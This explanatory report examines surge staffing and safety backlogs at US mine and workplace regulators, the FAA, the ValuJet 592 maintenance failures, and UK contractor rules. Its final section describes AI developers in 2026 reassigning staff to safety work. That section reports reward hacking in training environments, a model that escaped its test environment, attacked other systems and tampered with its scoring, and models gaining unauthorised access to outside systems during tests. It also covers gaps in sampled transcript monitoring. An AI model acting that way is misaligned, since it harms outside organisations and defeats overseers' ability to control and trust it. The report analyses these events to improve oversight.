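MSHA also moved $2.1 million of the $4.5 million it had set aside for the backlog to the more urgent investigation of Upper Big Branch, which was taking longer and costing more than expected. Congress had provided money specifically for both purposes.

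The department extended the project to 30 September 2011 by transferring another $2 million, and planned to hire 15 to 20 more temporary staff. The end date still depended on the budget rather than on the number of cases. The July count was taken two months before that date, so it cannot show whether the backlog returned after the temporary staff left.

In its budget request for fiscal 2012, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission assumed that it would receive 11,000 new cases a year, or about 917 a month. In the first six months of the surge, while the temporary staff were still settling in, it disposed of about 707 a month. If it had returned to that rate, the number of pending cases would have grown by about 210 a month. To prevent this, the permanent staff would have had to work much faster under the new procedures or receive fewer contested citations.

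### Inspections completed on paper

MSHA's records of completed inspections should show whether the hiring after 2006 had a lasting effect. Unfortunately, auditors have found errors in them repeatedly.

In the 2007 audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that MSHA had counted 51 inspections in District 4 as complete although inspectors had started and then cancelled them. At Crandall Canyon, a Utah mine where miners died in August 2007, an inspector had dated some forms about four months before the inspection began and could not explain why. In October 2007, MSHA started a "100 Percent Plan" to complete every required inspection.

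MSHA reported that it completed 100% of mandatory inspections in fiscal 2019 and 2020, and 99.71% in 2021. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimated in *COVID-19* (2023) that MSHA had failed to complete 1,589 mandatory inspections between fiscal 2018 and 2021.

Most of the difference came from visits to mines that turned out not to be operating. In 982 cases, MSHA decided that such a visit removed the need for an inspection. Auditors estimated that inspectors had wrongly coded another 598 unsuccessful visits as inspections. In the remaining nine of the 1,589 cases, MSHA missed the inspection without making any such visit.

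The agency objected that these visits were genuine attempts to inspect. The objection is reasonable, because the law forbids inspectors to warn operators that they are coming, and some mines work only on certain days. But an inspector who finds the gate locked cannot check the roof or the air, so the visit does not make the miners safer.

The figure of 1,589 is equivalent to about 2% of the 78,598 mandatory inspections the auditors analysed. The true total may be higher, because more than 9,000 mines had changed status and the auditors could not test them. Even so, a rate of around 98% would be respectable, and it does not suggest that the inspectorate had collapsed.

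The later figure doesn't show an improvement on 2006, when MSHA missed roughly 6% of inspections at underground coal mines. It covers every kind of mine, and fewer coal mines or easier sites could lower the rate without any gain in staff capacity. The auditors also found many of the same faults in 2023 as in a 2011 audit of other mines. Even a long series of completion rates is of little use for measuring decay if the agency counted failed visits as successes throughout.

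### The rise and fall in workplace inspectors

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects most other American workplaces. The number of inspectors it employs has risen and fallen more than once in a little over a decade.

| Date | Federal OSHA inspectors |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 860 |
| 2021 | 750 |
| February 2024 | 846 |
| June 2025 | 736 |

OSHA gained 96 inspectors in about three years and then lost 110 in sixteen months, leaving it with fewer than before the increase. The figures for the gain come from WorkCompCentral's *Staffing Continues to Plague OSHA*, and those for the loss from Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Both outlets took them from the Labor Department's inspector general.

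The inspector general estimated that an inspector can take up to five years to train fully, so someone who joined in 2022 might not finish until 2027. If the people who left by mid-2025 were mostly recent recruits, OSHA paid for much of their training and got little experienced work in return. If they were mostly veterans, it lost the people best able to train the recruits. The two cases would need different remedies, but they can't be distinguished from headcounts.

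They don't show what caused the fall either. *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* dates the loss to Donald Trump's second term, but its starting figure is from February 2024, eleven months before he returned to office, so some of the 110 may have left under his predecessor.

At least three things could explain the fall in OSHA's staff numbers. If OSHA had hired people with temporary money, numbers should have started to fall when that money ran out, with the losses concentrated among staff on fixed-term contracts. A hiring freeze would leave existing contracts alone, and numbers would fall at the usual rate of resignations and retirements. A deliberate reduction, such as an offer of money to resign, would produce a sudden drop across all kinds of staff. Monthly staff counts by type of contract would distinguish between these explanations.

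Cuts by Congress are the least likely explanation. Jordan Barab, a deputy head of OSHA from 2009 to 2017 and a fierce critic of the Trump administration, acknowledges that Congress rejected most of the cuts the president proposed. An agency that keeps its budget can still lose inspectors if it stops recruiting or makes its staff want to leave. Barab also quotes Joe Main, who ran MSHA under Barack Obama, as saying that the administration had removed hundreds of people from the agency. Main gave no figures for inspectors, so his claim needs the thorough investigation he called for.

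AIHA's *Office of Inspector General Outlines “Significant Challenges” for OSHA, MSHA* (2026) reports that OSHA and the states that run their own programmes expected to have about 1,720 inspectors between them in 2026, or one for every 84,000 workers. This total includes state employees, so comparing it with the 736 federal inspectors of 2025 would wrongly suggest an increase.

### Extra oversight of United Airlines

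The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) increased its oversight of United Airlines in early 2024 after a series of safety incidents. In October it reported no significant safety issues and ended the extra oversight. The Transportation Department's inspector general began an audit in May 2024 and published it in February 2026.

The auditors found that the office responsible for United had high turnover and 33% of its posts vacant, Shepardson of Reuters reported. The office had four inspectors for United's roughly 521 Boeing 737s, or one for every 130 aircraft, and three for its 53 Boeing 767s. It borrowed inspectors from other aircraft types to help with the 737s, but the auditors judged that it still could not complete all the required checks.

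When staff or travel money ran short, managers told inspectors to do some inspections remotely, although FAA policy required them to postpone any inspection they could not do on site. According to the Associated Press, the auditors warned that remote inspectors might miss or misidentify maintenance problems. Remote inspections also made the staff shortage harder to see, because they counted as done when postponed ones would have shown up as overdue.

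The auditors described a loss of institutional knowledge at the office but did not trace it to the period of extra oversight. Retirements that nobody had planned for could have caused it without any surge. Still, the FAA had announced a return to normal oversight at an office that was struggling to provide it. An exit criterion based only on the airline's safety record would have allowed this. A better criterion would also have required the permanent office to be able to do the routine work.

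### Permanent money and empty posts

In 1992, Congress created a more lasting source of money for reviewing new medicines by letting the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, which it uses to pay for reviewers. The fees come in every year, so the agency can offer permanent posts, and reviewers can stay long enough to make their training worthwhile. Income also grows with the workload if companies pay for each application. OSHA and MSHA could benefit from a similar arrangement because their inspectors take years to train, though an agency that depends on fees from the firms it regulates may find it harder to displease them.

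An agency can be short of staff even when it has funding. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial explosions and chemical leaks, had at least 17 unfinished investigations in September 2022. It had a dozen investigators, down from more than 20 in the previous decade, and had filled only 27 of its 44 approved posts. Insurance Journal reports that the inspector general responsible for the board blamed vacancies, leadership disputes and poor internal reviews, and found that the board could not use all the resources Congress had given it.

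The board had completed three investigations in 2021 and three more by September 2022. At three or four a year, its staff would have needed four to six years to finish the 17, even if they had opened no new ones. Temporary investigators might have finished some sooner, but their reports would have gone through the same slow reviews and divided board. The agency needed to fix those problems and fill its permanent posts before surge hiring could do much good.

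## Accident investigations and rules on permanent staffing

Staffing figures like the mine inspectorate's rarely show how a particular job went wrong, but accident investigators can reconstruct the job. They did so after ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades on 11 May 1996, about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board.

*In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the fire to oxygen generators in the cargo hold. These steel cylinders supply oxygen to passengers' masks if the cabin loses pressure. A tug on the mask pulls out a pin, and a spring-loaded hammer hits a small explosive charge. This starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and heats the cylinder's surface to about 230–260°C. An unused cylinder can go off the same way after mechanics remove it, unless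 they fit a safety cap over the firing mechanism.

### How the generators reached the aircraft

ValuJet had bought three second-hand MD-80 airliners and sent them to SabreTech, a maintenance firm in Miami. SabreTech's mechanics removed about 144 generators from two of the planes, mostly because the generators had passed their 12-year limit. The mechanics said only about six had been used up.

The second step on the job card was to cap any unused generator. SabreTech's Miami base had never done this job and had no caps in stock. The contract appears to have made ValuJet responsible for supplying them, but SabreTech never asked for any. The mechanics considered reusing the caps from the new generators, but those caps had to stay on until a final test of the masks. Mechanics taped down or cut the cords on the old generators and put most of them, uncapped, in cardboard boxes.

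The mechanic who signed the card for one aircraft knew that the job required caps but did not check whether anyone had fitted them. An inspector who also knew of the requirement signed after a lead mechanic assured him that the parts store would take care of it. The mechanic who signed for the other aircraft had removed only about ten generators himself. He said his lead mechanic had told him to "go out there and sell this job", which he took to mean getting the paperwork signed.

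A mechanic left some of the boxes in the shipping area without telling anyone there what they held. In early May a manager had the area tidied because a potential customer was coming to inspect it. A clerk repacked the generators and had a colleague describe them as empty on the shipping ticket. ValuJet's staff then loaded the five boxes onto Flight 592, although the airline had no authority to carry hazardous materials.

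### A workforce that was mostly temporary

NTSB's investigators counted SabreTech's Miami workforce on three dates.

| Date | SabreTech employees | Contract workers | Contract share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1995 | 236 | 326 | 58% |
| 11 January 1996 | 240 | 257 | 52% |
| 8 May 1996 | 265 | 351 | 57% |

The number of contract workers fell by a fifth and then rose by more than a third, while the number of employees changed much less. SabreTech routinely used agencies to match its workforce to its workload, so it depended on temporary staff over the long term, with repeated small surges. The firm closed the base in January 1997. The case therefore can't show whether the permanent staff would have been weaker or stronger after the temporary workers left.

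SabreTech depended even more on contractors for the work on ValuJet's three aircraft, where they made up 442 of the 587 people who recorded hours. About 36% of these contractors held a mechanic's licence, compared with 66% of the SabreTech employees. Using unlicensed workers was legal because American rules required a licence only for those directly in charge of the work. But SabreTech relied on the agencies to check the contractors' qualifications, and began checking them itself only after the crash.

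The contract with ValuJet set a penalty of $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late. On 26 April, two days after the first deadline, SabreTech ordered all maintenance staff, including managers, to work seven days a week until it had delivered the three aircraft. One mechanic described 12-hour shifts. SabreTech therefore combined two forms of surge, agency labour and overtime.

In all, 72 people spent about 910 hours working on the generators, an average of less than 13 hours each. SabreTech had no consistent way of briefing a new shift and no system for tracking which tasks each shift had done. With so many people each doing a small part of the job, workers could easily have assumed that someone else had dealt with the caps. The NTSB criticised the handovers but thought it unclear whether they had contributed to the accident.

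### Which failures the investigators blamed

The NTSB named three probable causes: SabreTech's failure to prepare, package and identify the generators properly, ValuJet's failure to oversee its contract maintenance, and the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. It did not list the use of temporary workers as a probable cause.

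The account of the sign-offs doesn't identify the mechanics or the inspector as contractors or employees. Even if all of them had been contractors, this would be weak evidence against temporary staff. Contractors made up three-quarters of the people working on these aircraft, so if they were as careful as everyone else, they would probably make about three-quarters of the mistakes.

The evidence of poor supervision is much stronger. ValuJet had three representatives at SabreTech, two of them consultants from outside firms, and the contract did not allow them to supervise or control SabreTech's workers. One representative said he had seen generators without caps and had asked several people to move a box of them, which took more than three weeks. He did not follow up on the missing caps. ValuJet had also audited SabreTech in February 1996 and found some minor faults, but also that SabreTech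 did not keep proper records of scrapped parts with a limited life, which included old oxygen generators. SabreTech had not replied in writing by the time of the crash.

The FAA paid little attention to the people who did ValuJet's heaviest maintenance. Its staff carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of the airline between October 1993 and the crash, but the FAA inspector overseeing ValuJet's maintenance never completed one at the contractor SabreTech. The inspector responsible for SabreTech had 30 other certificate holders to oversee.

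ValuJet grew from two aircraft to 52 in less than three years. The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office, which oversaw the airline, asked for more inspectors. His superiors refused because, according to a staffing model, he might already have too many. In February 1996 the FAA began a 120-day programme of extra inspections at ValuJet, and the Atlanta office reduced its surveillance of other airlines to concentrate on ValuJet. By 1 May, inspectors had made 306 visits under the programme, but none to SabreTech, whose hangar held the generators, or to ValuJet's other heavy-maintenance contractors.

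Lopez reported in Flight International that the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, blamed "failure up and down the line". That seems fair, but it also means nobody can say how much difference a permanent workforce would have made.

### What one crash can show

The investigation shows that a job can be fully signed off without being done properly, even when several people know what is missing. It also shows that this can happen when the task is unfamiliar, a part is missing, a delivery is late and no one is clearly responsible for the whole job. Anyone planning a surge has reason to check for the same combination.

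The SabreTech investigation can't show how often accidents follow surge hiring. Investigators went there because an aircraft had crashed, and they did not visit a sample of hangars where temporary mechanics had worked to a deadline without incident. Estimating the risk would require data on hangars with and without accidents, including similar ones staffed mainly by employees. Permanent staff can fail in similar ways, as the inspectors at Upper Big Branch did.

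Hindsight makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. Readers of the report know that the boxes mattered, but in April 1996 the boxes were sitting among many other parts. Hindsight also makes remedies look more reliable than they are. The NTSB concluded that an inspector might have noticed the missing caps if the job card had required an inspector's signature. But one inspector did notice and signed a related card anyway, so a second signature might have changed nothing.

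People's memories are another problem, because after a fatal crash each witness had a reason to remember events in a way that cleared him. A mechanic said a supervisor had told him that SabreTech had no caps, but the supervisor said nobody had ever mentioned them. The ValuJet representative said he had warned an inspector, a supervisor and a project manager about the generators, and all three denied it.

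Documents written before the crash are better evidence. The penalty clause and the order to work seven days a week show that the pressure was real. On 14 February 1996, staff at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether to make ValuJet requalify as an airline immediately, though neither ValuJet nor the Atlanta office saw their report until after the crash. Alaska Airlines' card for the same job, also written before the crash, required mechanics to discharge every generator they removed, so a safer practice was already available. Some caution is still necessary because investigators choose which old documents to read after they know the outcome, and many airlines that have not had a crash probably have critical reports in their files too.

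### At least half the shift

The FAA responded by requiring airlines to audit the contractors that did their major maintenance. The European guidance on Part-145, the rules for approved aircraft maintenance firms, limits the share of temporary staff. Britain kept Part-145 after it left the European Union.

The British version is the Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC 145.A.30(d) Personnel requirements*. It says that a firm's own employees should make up at least half of the maintenance workers in each work area, such as a hangar or workshop, on every shift. The stated reason is "organisational stability". The regulator may allow a temporary increase in contractors to meet a specific operational need, under an approved procedure that sets out the size of the increase, the contractors' work, and who is responsible for keeping the organisation stable. This wording was due to be replaced by AMC1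 145.A.30(d) on 1 July 2024, so a firm should check the newer text before relying on these details.

Counting by shift closes a loophole. If the regulator counted the whole workforce, a hangar with 60 employees by day and 40 contractors by night would pass, even though nobody on the night shift would be an employee. The rule also limits surges, since a shift of ten employees can take on at most ten contractors without an exception.

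SabreTech worked under American rules, but it would probably have failed this test, because contractors were in the majority on all three dates. Those dates were over six months apart, which would also have made it hard to call the arrangement temporary. In May 1996 the firm could have reached half across the site by giving permanent jobs to 43 of its 351 contractors. The same people would still have been removing the same generators, and the generators would still have lacked caps. In time, the 43 might have learned more about the firm and felt freer to object, which is presumably the rule's aim, but that would have done little for an aircraft due in April.

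It can also be unclear who counts as an employee. The CAA observed that maintenance firms had greatly increased their use of agency workers and people who contract through companies they own. It also found that the guidance did not cover workers on zero-hours contracts, who have no guaranteed shifts. If a firm can count such workers as employees, it can meet the rule with people who may not be working there the following week.

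### The nuclear baseline

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects each operator to work out which jobs matter for safety and show that it has enough competent people to do them, rather than setting a percentage. The record of those jobs and people is called the *nuclear baseline*. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) sets out what inspectors should look for in it.

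The baseline should include every role that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly, now or later. This covers maintenance workers and people who write safety documents as well as managers. The baseline should go beyond the minimum crew needed to keep a reactor shut down, unless the operator intends only to keep it shut down. One person may fill several roles, but only if they have time for all of them and do not oversee their own work.

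An operator also has to allow for leave, sickness and training. Suppose a plant needs the equivalent of eight inspectors working all year, and each is available for 80% of the year. It then needs ten. If supervising contractors takes up another 15% of each inspector's time, the ten provide the equivalent of only six and a half, and the plant would need 13 to do the same work. A manager could use this calculation to estimate this burden before a surge begins.

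If staffing falls below the baseline, the operator must show that it understands the gap and has a credible plan to close it. It can recruit, move staff from elsewhere, hire contractors, or reduce or delay the work. ONR therefore accepts surges, provided the operator has people competent to oversee them.

Checking contractors' work is central to this approach because the operator must remain an "intelligent customer" that understands the work it buys. Contractors who work on a project basis can remain outside the baseline, but the people who check their work must be in it. A contractor embedded in the organisation, with the same training and procedures as its employees, can be in the baseline and can even do the checking. The operator must then identify which roles contractors hold, so that it knows what it would lose if they left, and plan how to replace them.

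ONR's main stated reason for these requirements is control. The operator is legally responsible for safety on its site, and it can't meet that responsibility if nobody there understands the work. Similarly, ValuJet remained responsible for its aircraft while SabreTech maintained them.

The legal requirement is licence condition 36, which applies to nuclear sites. As ONR restates it, an operator must maintain "adequate financial and human resources to ensure the safe operation of the licensed site". It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The guide is less binding. ONR says it writes such guides mainly for its own staff and publishes them so that operators know what to expect.

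The operator can measure changes against the baseline. Under condition 36, replacing one qualified employee with another need not trigger a review, but replacing an employee with a contractor does. The operator should also watch for the combined effect of many small changes and review the baseline at least once a year. This could reveal a gradual loss of capacity that a backlog count would not show, such as two resignations and a retirement during a year of heavy contracting.

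ONR suggests "hold points" before a new phase of a project, at which the operator confirms that it has the skills for the work ahead. The end of a surge would be a sensible time for one. A plant could keep its contractors until its own staff had shown that they could cover the baseline work without them.

### Whether the rules work

Both regulators give plausible reasons for their rules, but those reasons do not show that the rules reduce accidents. ONR's guide does not compare sites' safety before and after they adopted a baseline. Comparing British sites with one another would also be difficult, because they all operate under the same condition.

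A desire for stability also doesn't explain why aviation rules set the minimum share of permanent staff at half rather than at 40 or 60%. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported in 2011 that some respondents to its consultation on contracted maintenance staff wanted a lower minimum. Their view may have reflected cost as much as safety, but the exact figure looks like a judgement about what is reasonable.

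Exceptions to the rule that at least half of staff be employees would be a good source of evidence, because each should leave a record of when a firm increased its share of contractors and by how much. A regulator could compare inspection findings and repeat repairs before, during and after each increase with those at firms that stayed below the limit. Firms that apply for exceptions are likely to be unusually busy, so the comparison would have to allow for workload.

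ONR asks operators to track signs of strain, including backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of work. These measures would have given a warning at SabreTech, where seven-day weeks were company policy. They would also help to test the baseline itself. If sites with a complete baseline continued to have overtime and late maintenance, that would suggest the baseline was not a good measure of whether they had enough staff.

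### Room for outside specialists

ONR recognises good reasons for using contractors, including planned changes in workload, one-off projects and scarce skills. The scarcity of some skills is a strong argument against a strict limit on contractors. If a specialist inspection takes ten days a year at each site, one specialist needs about twenty sites to stay busy. A plant that employed its own specialist would pay a year's salary for ten days' work. That specialist would also get less practice, doing the inspection once a year instead of about twenty times.

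CAA's *GM to 147.A.105(c) Personnel requirements* applies this reasoning to schools that train aircraft mechanics. A school should have a core of permanent staff to do its minimum amount of teaching, but may hire part-time instructors for subjects it teaches only occasionally. Inspection teams could divide their work the same way, with permanent staff doing the tasks that recur often enough to keep them in practice.

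SabreTech had a contract with a Miami firm, Dangerous Goods Consultants, to package and label hazardous shipments, and the clerk who packed the generators was allowed to call the firm directly. He had no training in sending hazardous materials by air, and nobody had told him that the generators were dangerous. The consultants could have prevented the crash, but SabreTech didn't know enough to recognize that it needed them.

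This supports ONR's emphasis on the customer's own understanding more than it supports a limit on contractor numbers. Outsiders can bring knowledge that permanent staff lack. One of the mechanics who signed for the generators had learned at a previous job that they were dangerous, but SabreTech had no reliable way to use what he knew to make the shipment safe.

A cap on contractor numbers can still be useful where a regulator can't easily judge how well a firm checks its contractors, because counting them is easier than assessing their competence. It also stops a firm from gradually replacing its permanent staff until nobody is left to do the checking. But a cap can do harm if the deadline stays fixed. If SabreTech had been limited to one contractor for each of its 265 employees in May 1996, it would have had 86 fewer people to finish the same work, and its staff were already working seven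 days a week. For a cap to make the work safer, the firm must also be able to deliver late, which would have cost SabreTech $2,500 a day for each aircraft.

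## Temporary moves of staff to safety work at AI developers in 2026

SabreTech had to meet a deadline in its customer's contract, but AI developers set most of their own deadlines. When safety checks fall behind, they can slow the work that needs checking as well as add people to check it. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each moved engineers from other teams to safety and security work and paused some of its training and testing.

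The permanent core at an AI developer includes its safety-evaluation team, which tests models, vets training and test environments, and monitors for dangerous behaviour. Most of the people who joined this work in 2026 came from other teams at the same company. The evidence on these moves is much thinner than the evidence in Millstone's quarterly reports. It consists of the companies' own accounts, many written after embarrassing incidents, and press reports that often rely on unnamed employees.

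### How checks fell behind at Anthropic

Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for succeeding. Each task has an *environment*, which consists of the files and tools the model can use and the rules for scoring its work. Bad scoring rules may let a model collect the reward without doing the task, for example by editing the test meant to check its code. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and they worry that a model rewarded for cheating in training will also cheat elsewhere, so somebody has to vet each environment.

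Anthropic had been building tools to review training environments since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when staff noticed only late in training that the model tended to reward hack. The tools grew from a handful of automatic filters to a review of every environment before and during training, but a person still had to decide what to do with each environment the software flagged. In February 2026, staff discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring, Anthropic says, its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and flawed ones were appearing faster than staff could fix or remove them.

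Staff also discovered that some training runs had accidentally used a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide how it reached an answer. Staff traced the error to misconfigured software and found other faults in code that had become messy over time, a problem similar to postponed maintenance at a plant.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The permanent quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned each one to use only after fixing it. Having people check their own work is risky, but Anthropic also required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone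 could train on it again.

A freeze lets reviewers catch up only while it lasts. Suppose a developer's reviewers can vet 100 environments a month and other teams produce 100. If production doubles steadily over a year, about 600 environments will be waiting at the end. A one-month freeze lets the reviewers clear 100 of them, but production then resumes at 200 a month, and the queue is back to about 600 a month later.

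The effects of Anthropic's freeze had a better chance of lasting because staff changed how they make and review environments. New environments must follow an agreed specification, and technical safeguards now make it harder to train on a model's reasoning by accident. If these changes reduce the number of flawed environments, reviewers will have less to do even after production resumes.

The new system still let some flawed environments through. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. At the end of August, Anthropic was tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. Stricter criteria may slow each review, and the queue could then grow even though the reviewers were doing a better job.

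To test what unvetted environments can do, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that vetting matters, but it can't show how much harm the spring backlog did, because it used only flawed environments, whereas most of those in Anthropic's normal mix passed review.

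### The engineers who moved in spring

Anthropic's security team began a second effort in early April, after concluding that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. This was partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and partly because staff were using many more autonomous AI agents. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

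This prompted the company to move the roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company therefore created less new software to secure while adding people to secure its existing software.

Much of what the temporary staff changed should stay in place after they return to product work. They cut the number of accounts with permanent access to customer data or *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and retired old configurations. However, staff keep adding accounts and systems, and someone has to check the new ones.

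By early summer, most teams had met the exit criteria for returning to their former work. Ending a surge this way is better than ending it when the money runs out, as happened with the surge for contested mine citations in America. But Anthropic has not published the criteria. They might have required a team to remove a certain number of old accounts, or to show that the permanent security staff could manage without it. Only the second kind would guard against a renewed backlog. Anthropic also doesn't say what happened to the teams that had not met their criteria by early summer.

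Anthropic described moving 150 engineers in a post mostly about its response to the summer's incidents, but said in the same post that most of this security work came before July. Some readers could easily have thought the surge began in August, since Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company "is reallocating resources" and gave the move as an example. The date matters for assessing decay because, if the surge had begun in August, the incidents would have come before it and would not be evidence of how well it worked.

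### The testing that nobody covered

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. An outside company ran the test environment, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities.

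Anthropic acknowledges that its spring effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had relied largely on the environment being set up correctly. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The company's staff found the three intrusions by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each intrusion took place in a single run, a random sample of 1% of the transcripts would have had only about a 3% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample about a 27% chance.

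These intrusions point to a gap in what the surge covered rather than to decay, although Anthropic announced them within weeks of most teams meeting their exit criteria. The spring effort had not included outside test environments, so their protection did not weaken when the engineers returned to product work. KTVU reports that a configuration error at an outside testing firm also gave one of Meta's models internet access, which suggests that developers in general were not checking outside test environments closely enough.

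The surge might still have made the gap worse by drawing attention away from testing. At Millstone, clearing one backlog halved the number of independent safety reviews. Anthropic doesn't indicate that this happened, but it also doesn't report how many tests its staff monitored before April and during the surge.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It resumed most of this work once it had software that could block an escape attempt and alert a person. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review. The company had reviewed its environments a few months earlier, but reviewers were now looking for something they had not looked for in April, so the backlog doesn't show that their capacity had fallen.

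### The second move, in November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 with news of a further staff move. He wrote that he considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted the industry to slow down enough to develop it safely.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, *pre-training* (the long first stage of building a model) and the team that runs finished models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes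 this larger move as planned, so most of these employees had probably not started by the end of November.

The company also put off pre-training its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the extra six weeks were for changes in staffing and technology. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Tahiti Infos, the company will decide in January whether it is satisfied with its progress.

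Pre-training therefore has a review date and a loose condition for starting, but the staff moves seem to have neither. Mathur, Deutscher, Lotz and Scripps News describe the essay in some detail, and none mentions a date for anyone's return or exit criteria like those of the spring. Without such criteria, the pressure to send people back is likely to be greatest in January, because the pre-training specialists among them will be wanted for the new model just as it starts to need safety checks.

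Six weeks is also a short time to get much help from newcomers. Suppose an engineer needs a month to learn the work, takes up half of a trained colleague's time during that month, and then works at full speed. By the break-even formula for new inspectors, the team sees no net gain until a month and a half after the engineer arrives, which is about when pre-training is due to begin. People who already know Anthropic's software may learn faster, and some can do separate work that needs little teaching. Even so, most of the benefit of moving more than 100 people in December would come after January, if they stay.

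A second move within eight months could mean that the spring surge didn't last. It could equally mean that the company raised its standards, which is Amodei's explanation, or that there was more to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Doubling the pace of development doesn't necessarily double the number of safety checks, but a team that could keep up in early summer might well have fallen behind by November even if nobody had left.

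Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which he thought was typical of what AI tools were now uncovering across the industry. Like a count of closed inspections, this number is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues remain, how serious the fixed ones were, and how fast new ones appear. AI tools that find faults quickly will add to the repair work even if the software is no worse than before.

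The company is also trying to slow the work that makes new checks necessary. After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety staff can use the model during that time, once it is cleared for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is little time for a team that is already behind, but unlike a surge, the wait would recur with every such model.

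### A quarter of OpenAI's production engineers

OpenAI employees had complained about safety checks well before the company moved any staff to safety work. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra precautions followed. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

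This resembles the capability trap because meeting a release date took priority over work that might have prevented an emergency. The reporters saw the messages, so the warning is hard to doubt, but it is less certain that more monitoring would have stopped the attack. According to Ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI*, OpenAI rejected the claim that it takes risks lightly and pointed to its internal channels for reporting safety problems.

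In August, OpenAI redirected about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to improving its security infrastructure. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* attributes the figure to one unnamed source interviewed by Reuters. Thibault Sottiaux, an executive involved in product development, leads the effort. If the remaining engineers had to do all of the team's usual work, each would have about a third more to do. OpenAI could have avoided this by postponing some of that work, but that would have created a new backlog while the reassigned engineers cleared the one in security.

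According to the same Reuters report, the problems the engineers faced included a shared store that held much of OpenAI's code, where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. Researchers also often changed internal testing tools without anyone thoroughly checking the security of each change. A surge can finish the one-off job of moving files to restricted systems, but OpenAI will need permanent staff or software to keep checking every change to a testing tool.

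On 2 November, OpenAI announced another security sprint, this time with outside researchers from the firm Cathedral Systems (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). OpenAI called this its "next" sprint, so it may intend to hold them regularly. Regular sprints can be a sensible way to find faults that permanent staff have stopped noticing, but they can also be a sign that the backlog returns each time. OpenAI does not appear to publish the number of known faults still open at the start of each sprint, which would show whether the backlog is returning.

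OpenAI also reduced the amount of work that needed checking. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Deutscher reports that OpenAI then delayed its next flagship model in much the same way as Anthropic. Pausing evaluations made sense, even though they are part of safety work, because the test environments had themselves become dangerous.

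News reports don't make clear whether the redirected engineers have returned to product work. In a December memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business measure as it prepared to sell shares to the public. He also promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Brockman makes many of the day-to-day decisions about security, so he has to weigh both aims. The memo is a reason to expect pressure on the engineers to return, but it isn't evidence that they did.

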